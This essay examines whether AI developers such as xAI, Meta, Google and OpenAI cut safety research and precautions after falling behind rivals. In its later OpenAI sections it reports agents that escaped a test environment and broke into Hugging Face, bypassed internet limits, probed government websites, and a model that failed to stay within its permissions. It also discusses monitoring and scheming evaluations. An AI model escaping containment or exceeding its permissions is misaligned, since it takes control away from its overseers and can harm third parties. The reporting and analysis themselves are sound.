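Elon Musk had warned for years about the dangers of AI when he founded xAI in March 2023. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation a month after its founding, which committed it to benefiting society as well as its shareholders. It gave up that status in May 2024 but still claimed it in court a year later. xAI had never had a leading model when it gave up the status. The change withdrew a promise, but it is little evidence of whether xAI cut safety research.

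xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) came out in February 2025. It applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, and it promised an updated version within three months. Dataconomy (2025) reported in May that xAI had missed this deadline, and that the non-profit SaferAI had rated its risk management "very weak".

The final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), followed on 20 August. It allowed the release of a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on MASK. That test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Filters would block help with five stages of making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on the model's ordinary refusals, because outside testers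 had found its models less skilled than a human professional.

The second condition drew the sharpest criticism. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with whether a model would cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The limit is also loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

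Most of the tests in the August framework came from outside xAI. xAI used public benchmarks for virology, laboratory work and hacking, and measured sycophancy with a method Anthropic had introduced. Using outside tests was reasonable as long as xAI had staff who could check that they worked on Grok.

xAI has revised the document at least twice since. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force from 30 June, describes a mission of building truth-seeking AI "with rigorous safety and security at every stage of development". It adds harmful manipulation to the list of major risks and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. But its sections on analysing and accepting risks have no numerical limits like those of August 2025. They refer instead to risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins", so an outsider would find it harder to show that xAI had broken its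 own rules.

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet for July 2026 cites xAI's August 2025 framework, although xAI had replaced it in December 2025. The grade for that domain may therefore not reflect xAI's rules at the time.

### A safety team of two or three

The best evidence on xAI's safety staff is a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Two people told the reporters that the AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. That is mostly work on precautions, so even two or three probably overstates the number of people doing research.

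xAI loosened its precautions during the same year. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI and promoted a new measure of success, the number of seconds users spent talking to its chatbot, Grok. xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer, according to two people, that rule had changed. xAI also released AI companions with instructions to keep users emotionally attached.

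xAI was not clearly behind on models at the time. Grok 4 topped Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in July 2025. But Grok's app ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a sore point for Musk. If competition led xAI to loosen its rules, the pressure came from trailing in users rather than in capability. A ranking of models would have missed it.

Three of xAI's senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December. That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that between 29 December and 8 January Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

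Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He added that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and that xAI fixes any failure immediately. X said it would block sexualised edits of real people where the law forbids them. xAI and Musk did not answer the *Post*'s detailed questions.

The scandal also led xAI to advertise new safety jobs. One was for someone to build systems that detect abuse, spam and threats to children. xAI clearly needed such a person, but the work would mainly have made its own products safer.

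### "Catch-up" and the missing safety team

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, about a week after the SpaceX deal. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) says he led research and safety at the company. The same week, Musk presented a new structure with four divisions: the main Grok model, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate whole companies with software. The chart he posted did not mention a safety team.

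Two former employees then described the company anonymously in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). The first said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase", had let its safety team go, and had little review left beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. The second, who had left before the restructuring, said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that, for a long time, engineers put changes into the live product without human review.

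The second source also said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because, to Musk, safety means censorship, in a sense. This is a former employee's account, and Musk has not put it that way himself, but it fits his public complaints about "woke" AI. The motive doesn't depend on xAI being behind, since someone who regards content rules as censorship would presumably want to remove them from the best model in the world too.

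Musk disputed this account. He described some departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to the lack of a safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job at xAI and that a separate department would be fake and have no power. He added that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest car and the safest rocket without safety teams.

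This argument has some merit for precautions. The engineers who build a feature are often best placed to test it, and a team of three may be unable to stop a launch that the owner wants. But the argument holds only if the engineers do check for safety, and the second source said they mostly didn't. It is also a poor argument about research, because working out how to catch a model that behaves well only during tests can take a year or more, and an engineer with a product deadline is unlikely to do that on the side.

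Both sources had left the company and may have had grievances. Their accounts agree with the *Post*'s figures and with Musk's own chart, so xAI probably had little or no dedicated safety staff in February. But neither source said that xAI had moved safety researchers to catch-up work. They complained about the catch-up phase and about safety separately, and readers may have inferred a connection between the two.

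By March, Musk himself had conceded that Grok lagged its main competitors, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up*. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was rebuilding the company from the ground up. *The SpaceXAI Exodus* (Wayt) later reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left Grok since the acquisition, through layoffs, firings and resignations. All the co-founders except Musk had also left. xAI was therefore losing people who worked on capabilities too, so it isn't clear that safety's share of the staff fell by much.

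### A cut or a programme never built

The timing partly supports the claim that xAI cut back on safety as it fell behind. Its best model led the field in July 2025 and trailed by early 2026, and the company lost safety staff in between. But there is little sign that xAI had much safety research to cut, since it has no papers on the Future of Life Institute's list. Its safety team was also tiny throughout 2025, including the weeks when Grok 4 was ahead.

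xAI seems to have cut precautions on top of a research programme that it never built. The cut may have been large in percentage terms, since going from three people to none is a fall of 100%. But it took almost nothing away from the world's safety research. The more useful question about xAI is why a company with billions of dollars and an owner who talks often about AI risk did not start such a programme in 2023 or 2024.

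Unpublished research could change this assessment somewhat. The June 2026 framework says that xAI's work on loss of control focuses on supervising models as they grow more capable, training them not to deceive, and testing AI agents in closed environments. Some of that would count as safety research if xAI were inventing methods rather than applying other people's, but the framework's description is weak evidence that xAI is doing the work at all. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, although xAI had not answered its survey.

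### Meta before the Muse models

Meta has a much longer research record than xAI, so it had more research to cut. It also made two cuts that critics could cite as examples of tapering safety research. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs across its AI organisation, including some at FAIR, its long-established research laboratory.

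When Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, it was behind OpenAI, but its safety research doesn't seem to have shrunk, since its paper count rose the following year. The team had worked largely on problems such as bias in Meta's products, and the Institute's list mostly leaves out that kind of work. Many of the team's members kept their jobs, though reassigning them may have weakened Meta's checks on its own products.

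Meta had more clearly fallen behind by the time of the 2025 cuts. It had planned to release its largest model, Behemoth, in the spring, but postponed it to June and then to the autumn or later. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in May that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and that the delay had raised doubts inside the company about its AI spending. That summer Meta set up a group called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The October cuts spared the small team within the group that was building the next models.

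These dates are consistent with Meta reducing open-ended research to concentrate on catching up. Safety research may have suffered along with everything else, but there is no public count of the safety researchers among the 600. The cuts also don't show that Meta treated safety worse than other long-term research, since FAIR may have lost people in every field at the same rate.

### The Muse models and their safety reports

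Meta released Muse Spark, the new group's first model, on 8 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its methods from scratch and claimed it could match its previous model with less than a tenth of the computing power. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a revised safety framework and a safety report on the new model.

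Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. The last of these is new for Meta. The framework requires a report with each major release, giving test results, the safeguards Meta has added and its reasons for going ahead. The first report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, concluded that the remaining risk of using the model in Meta's own assistant was acceptable. *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigned the same risk category to a version of the model that coordinates several AI agents.

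In its report of 9 July, Meta (2026) disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the framework's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The report lists two teams as its authors, one for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, and another for AI security. Meta does not give the size of either team in this list or in its answers to the Institute's survey.

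Meta also made more use of outsiders. It gave external testers several versions of Muse Spark before release. Some of its own tests used PropensityBench, which puts models through simulated high-stakes situations. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI led the development of PropensityBench, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, now also covers catastrophic risks. But the Future of Life Institute found no Meta programme that funds or mentors outside safety researchers.

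The same revision weakened some of Meta's promises. The earlier framework required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the "critical" threshold, while the new one calls for development to continue with mitigations. At the "high" threshold, Meta was previously not supposed to release the model, but now it may do so with mitigations. If the old rule had still applied in July, it could have delayed Muse Spark 1.1, or at least required Meta to show that its safeguards had brought the model back below the threshold. Meta last updated the framework on 7 April, the day before releasing the first model under it, so nobody outside the company had the new rules in advance to judge the release against.

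In September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had said a Muse model was delayed over safety and security concerns, but had suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. A delay for those reasons would be real evidence of caution, because Meta was still trying to catch up and had something to lose by waiting. But outsiders have trouble telling whether a model is late because it is unsafe or because, like Behemoth, it is disappointing.

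### Two readings of Meta's improvement

Meta's record may show that a trailing developer can expand its safety work if it wants to. But Meta may have done more safety work because it was catching up, as the tapering claim would predict.

| Period | Meta's position | Meta's safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Broke up its Responsible AI team and published no qualifying papers |
| 2024 | Closer to the leaders, after Llama 3.1 in July | Published five papers |
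| 2025 | Further behind, after Llama 4 and the Behemoth delay | Published one paper and cut about 600 AI jobs |
| January to May 2026 | Closer again, after Muse Spark in April | Published three papers, a new framework and its first Muse safety report |
| July to September 2026 | Ahead of Google on some tests by its own account, but behind OpenAI and Anthropic | Published a report on a "high risk" model and said it had delayed another |

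The paper counts favour the second reading, but only weakly. Meta published more in the years when it was closer to the front and less in the year when it lost ground, but the numbers are very small. If six papers fell at random across two years, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time.

The pattern is weaker still if we allow for the time it takes to write a paper. With a lag of six to twelve months, the low count for 2025 would partly reflect decisions made before the Llama 4 disappointment, when Meta was doing well, and the recovery would reflect decisions made after it, when Meta was at its lowest point. The departures of 2025 could still have delayed papers already under way.

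The dates are more informative about precautions, which Meta expanded while it was behind. It had to write its framework and build and run its tests before it released Muse Spark, so it did much of that work while its best public model was still Llama 4. It did more in July, when it still had not overtaken the two leading companies. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta claimed Muse Spark 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning but did not say how it compared with the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

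A defender of the second reading could reply that Meta's managers knew in late 2025 that the new model was going well, and spent according to the position they expected to reach. That is possible, but if expected position counts as much as actual position, any increase in spending by a trailing developer can be attributed to hope of recovery, which makes the tapering claim very hard to test.

A third explanation, which depends on neither reading, is that Meta took more precautions because its models became more capable. Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold, and a developer with such a model has more to test and guard against, wherever it ranks. Several leading companies added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and Meta may have reached the same level of capability about a year later. This explains the growth in precautions well, but the papers less well.

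On the whole, the dates support the first reading for precautions. Nine papers in three and a half years are too few to settle the question for research.

### Owners, money, reputation and law

The owners' stated concern about AI risk is a poor guide to their companies' safety work. Musk has warned about dangerous AI for longer and more loudly than Zuckerberg, but Meta has a larger safety programme than xAI. Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from checks and balances rather than from restricting access, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He says that if one AI system can hack computers, the answer is to give everyone an AI system to defend theirs.

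That view has probably affected what kind of safety work Meta does more than how much it does. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, along with an essay by Zuckerberg. Meta can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. Musk seems to have influenced xAI more directly, if the former employees are right that he set its direction himself and that decisions often came out of a company-wide group chat that included him.

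Money only partly explains whether a developer keeps up its safety research, because a rich parent company can afford the research but its managers still have to want it. Meta's advertising business could fund its AI division through a bad year, which may be why Meta spent more on precautions in 2026 despite a failed model in 2025. But xAI also gained a rich parent in February 2026, and the reports that it had no safety team came out within two weeks.

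Reputation put different pressure on the two companies. Meta has billions of users and a history of public anger over children's safety, an issue on which a jury found against it for $375 million, so it has a good deal to protect. xAI's scandal brought investigations and led it to advertise safety jobs. Yet average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. The scandal may not have caused the increase, but the publicity evidently didn't drive users away. A developer that measures success in users could conclude that it had little to fear from such a scandal.

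The dates of some of these documents fit legal deadlines better than they fit the companies' rankings. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's frontier AI transparency law took effect, and states that it complies with that law. The June 2026 version borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and the three leading developers also updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

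xAI did not welcome every such rule. On 29 December, the day before it updated its framework, it sued to block a separate California law that requires companies to disclose their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company was evidently willing to publish a description of its precautions when the law required one, but unwilling to publish information that might help its rivals. Neither law required it to do any safety research.

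## Google and OpenAI: leaders that were overtaken

xAI had almost no safety research to cut, and Meta has spent the years since 2023 trying to catch up. Google and OpenAI each led the field with a well-known safety research programme already in place, and each then lost the lead. Their records therefore come closest to a before-and-after test of tapering. Google loosened its precautions after ChatGPT overtook it, but its main safety research team grew. OpenAI's best-documented failure to support safety research happened while it was still ahead.

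### Google's faster reviews

Google was arguably the leading developer of language models before ChatGPT. In 2017, its researchers had introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and it had built chatbots that it mostly kept from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". At first Google had lost its lead only in products, but in March 2023 GPT-4 overtook its models as well.

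In January 2023 the same newspaper described an internal presentation that proposed a "green lane" to review AI products faster. Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. It announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, a few weeks later and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March.

Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that the staff who checked Google's products for ethical problems felt sidelined. Current and former employees said managers had told them not to get in the way of the new AI tools. Jen Gennai, who led this group, had overruled her reviewers' assessment that Bard was not ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google said it was still investing in this work.

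These reports describe weaker precautions within months of a developer losing its lead, and the "code red" suggests that competition was probably the cause. They cover safety research much less. Google laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team in January 2023, but it laid off about 12,000 people in that round, so the team may have fared no worse than others.

Google's ethics researchers had also clashed with management before 2023, while the company was ahead and not yet in a hurry. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

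### Google's safety research in the same years

In April 2023 Google responded to losing ground by merging its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. The merger put DeepMind's safety researchers in the organisation that built Google's commercial models. This could have given them better access to those models, or exposed them to more pressure from product deadlines.

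The safety team grew after the merger. In August 2024 three of its leaders, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, a total of about 90% in some 20 months. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Google trailed OpenAI for most of that time, so it expanded its safety research in absolute terms after losing its lead. The three leaders did not say how fast the rest of Google DeepMind was growing, so the safety team's share of the company could still have fallen.

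Google's published output is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's count on the Future of Life Institute's list fell from 13 safety papers in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. The decline also doesn't fit well with the idea that developers cut safety research when they fall behind, since Google was recovering its position during those years. In early 2026 it published safety papers at a faster rate than in any of the three previous years.

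A change in publishing rules could also have lowered the count. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to vet papers more strictly and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. If it held back some safety papers, the 2025 count understates how much safety research its staff did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of how far safety research and precautions can diverge. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. About three weeks later it published a short card, which experts quoted by TechCrunch found lacking in detail. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a commitment it had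 made at the Seoul AI summit. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

During the weeks when the card was missing, Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on its technical approach to AGI safety, so its researchers were evidently still at work. The late card was a lapse in disclosure. It came when Google was drawing level with OpenAI or passing it, about two years after Google fell behind, so falling behind probably doesn't explain it.

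Google's most recent change did come after OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken it again by the summer of 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in early September Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models.

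This was a transfer of staff that mainly affected precautions, and it was part of a wider change of leadership. Hassabis had given up day-to-day management the month before to become the laboratory's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, still leads its technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

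Two members of those teams, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned in September 2026, and their reasons provide a small amount of inside evidence about whether Google DeepMind cut safety research. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that both warned about the pace of AI development across the industry. Neither accused Google DeepMind of cutting safety research. Engels said he had enjoyed his job there, and he joined METR to study how misalignment arises during training. The public may lose little from his move, and may even gain if METR publishes more of what he finds than Google would have.

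### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI was clearly ahead in July 2023, four months after releasing GPT-4, when it created a team called Superalignment. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), based on conversations with six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, reports that the team never received anything close to that share. It drew a much smaller amount from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew.

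The promise was vague enough to cause trouble by itself. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of that capacity for the team throughout, and its total capacity had tripled every year, the team's share of the total would have fallen below 7% after one year and to about 2% after two, without OpenAI breaking the promise.

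OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones.

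OpenAI did not give the team resources it had promised, and then closed it. The company formally transferred the team's staff, but resignations reduced the number of people working on safety. A former researcher estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August.

OpenAI was ahead when it promised Superalignment computing power and still at or near the front when it closed the team, so tapering can't explain why the team didn't get all it was promised. Ordinary underinvestment can, because OpenAI could use the same chips immediately to serve customers or train its next model. Rivals were catching up by early 2024, so competition may have added to the pressure. But that would be pressure on a leader from a close follower, which would support a broader claim that racing harms safety research at every developer.

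Internal politics probably mattered too. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after that, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

OpenAI's annual count of papers on the Future of Life Institute's list was highest in 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team, although some of those papers probably reported work the team had begun. There was also a respectable case for moving safety researchers into the main research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered whether they might do better there than in a separate group, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

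OpenAI's safety research was already short of resources while the company led, so a shortage there in 2026 would show tapering only if it were worse than before.

### How OpenAI fell behind

Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 with the release of Gemini 3. In early December, Altman sent employees a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI also wound down several projects unrelated to language models, and the teams behind its image and video generators had to work with limited resources, according to Dataconomy. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI remained committed to long-term research.

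The known cuts in this reorganisation were to capability research and products outside the core business. Safety research may have suffered too, since it also does little to improve ChatGPT in the short term, but no published figures show this.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI in sales. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI's annual revenue reportedly grew from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, while Anthropic's grew from $9 billion to $47 billion by May.

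OpenAI was thus trailing a rival but still growing quickly, unlike the airlines and factories that neglected safety as their profits shrank. Its managers knew it was behind. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic among business customers.

### OpenAI's safety reorganisations

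OpenAI has dissolved or reorganized a group with a safety role at least five times since 2024. Two of these changes came while it was at or near the front, and three came after Google overtook it.

| Date | Group | What happened | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Staff transferred after its leaders resigned | At or near the front |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Staff transferred after its head resigned | At or near the front |
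| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Seven staff transferred | Behind Google |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | New reporting line, under a research executive | Close to the front on models, behind Anthropic in revenue |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Work divided by subject; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team | As above |

The Mission Alignment team is the least important of these for safety research. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and then left in July.

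OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research the same month, as Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

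Changing who safety researchers report to does not by itself cut safety research. It could help them by involving them earlier in a model's development, or weaken them by making one executive responsible for both speed and caution. Chen attributed the change to OpenAI training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He was describing competitive pressure, but a leader trying to stay ahead would feel it too. Gizmodo raised the possibility that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this.

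In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

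Both sides agree that the work has been divided among senior staff by subject, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. They disagree about whether the people who do it still form a team. This matters because a model's abilities can combine, and a specialist in biology and a specialist in hacking might each miss a danger that someone looking at both would notice.

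Reports also differ on whether anyone lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", while Constantin found no sign of any. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. On present evidence, OpenAI reassigned the team's responsibilities, which were mostly for precautions. If Scandinaro's new role involves research into risks that nobody yet knows how to control, the change may have added a little safety research.

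The change came after OpenAI lost its lead, but it may have had another motive. OpenAI called it "streamlining" ahead of a public share sale, and Altman had been telling employees to drop "side quests". A company preparing to sell shares might simplify its organisation this way even if it were in first place.

The departures are more worrying than the organisation charts. Within about six weeks, besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. But leaders outside safety also left that summer, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer.

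Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI race, argues that it is "probably not an accident" that OpenAI's most serious safety failures came after it fell behind Anthropic. The timing suggests a connection, and a company in a hurry may well supervise its agents less carefully. But safety leaders were already leaving OpenAI in 2024, before it fell behind. Its agents had also become more capable by 2026, so accidents would have been more serious even if OpenAI had been just as careful as before.

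OpenAI's papers don't show whether it cut safety research after falling behind. In the first five months of 2026 it published safety research as fast as in its best year. But work on many of those papers probably began before Gemini 3 appeared, and any effect of the July changes would show up only in 2027.

### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI also gave up time, which a developer trying to catch up can least spare. It paused internal access to a model that could work on one problem for a long time, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used those failures to build new tests and a system that monitors a model's whole sequence of actions. The company then restored limited access. The pause was a precaution, but the new tests and monitoring methods,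 which OpenAI described publicly, were at least partly research.

Larger pauses followed an attack in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).

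OpenAI also promised stricter alignment requirements, more isolated test environments and "significantly more" computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning. It gave no figure, and such monitoring would count mainly as a precaution rather than research. A developer could greatly increase its total safety computing this way without giving its safety researchers any more.

In late September OpenAI paused training and most other tool-using work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its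 permissions.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that falling behind makes a developer reckless. OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic and risked losing customers with each week of delay. However, shelving one model may have hurt OpenAI only modestly, since its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the Intelligence Index by mid-November.

Fear of liability is a plausible explanation. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm takes more care when its main worry is paying for an accident, and by autumn OpenAI had good reason for that worry. In November California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. Even if they are true, they don't show that falling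 behind was the cause, because a company can put growth first whether it is ahead or behind.

The same week, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would study its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish what it finds, so its work should add to public safety research as well as to OpenAI's precautions.

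OpenAI acknowledged that the programme also helps it meet commitments under a White House accord, so the decision was not purely its own. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot programme as much more restrictive.

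## Promises that depend on a developer's place in the race

OpenAI decided on its 2026 pauses as problems arose, but several developers have stated in advance what they would do if a rival got ahead or was less careful. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was about to win the race. Later statements mostly give a developer more freedom when its rivals are close behind or careless. Nearly all of them concern pauses and safeguards rather than safety research.

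### Helping a rival that gets there first

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious". It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for the promise and left the details to separate agreements.

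In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such a promise could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if the leader believed it, because the leader cuts safety only when the trailing team might overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, a leader that knew its rival would stop could raise its safety from 0.3 to 1, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. But, as with publishing safety research, a trailing team that hates losing gains little by making the leader safer. The developers most likely to keep the promise are therefore those that care little about who wins.

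No trailing developer appears to have acted on this clause or a similar one. The closest case may be from November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger just after dismissing Altman. But OpenAI was ahead at the time, so the clause didn't apply.

By late 2026 Anthropic ranked first on both the Intelligence Index and the AI Safety Index, so it had a fair claim to be the kind of project OpenAI had promised to stop competing with. OpenAI kept competing with it. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke its promise, because Anthropic's lead was small and nobody had shown that Anthropic was likely to build AGI within two years. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and it would have to decide when it had the most to lose by stopping.

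The charter also contains a reason not to stop. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affects society. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the promise stands.

### Responding to a careless rival

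OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If another developer releases a system that reaches either one without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

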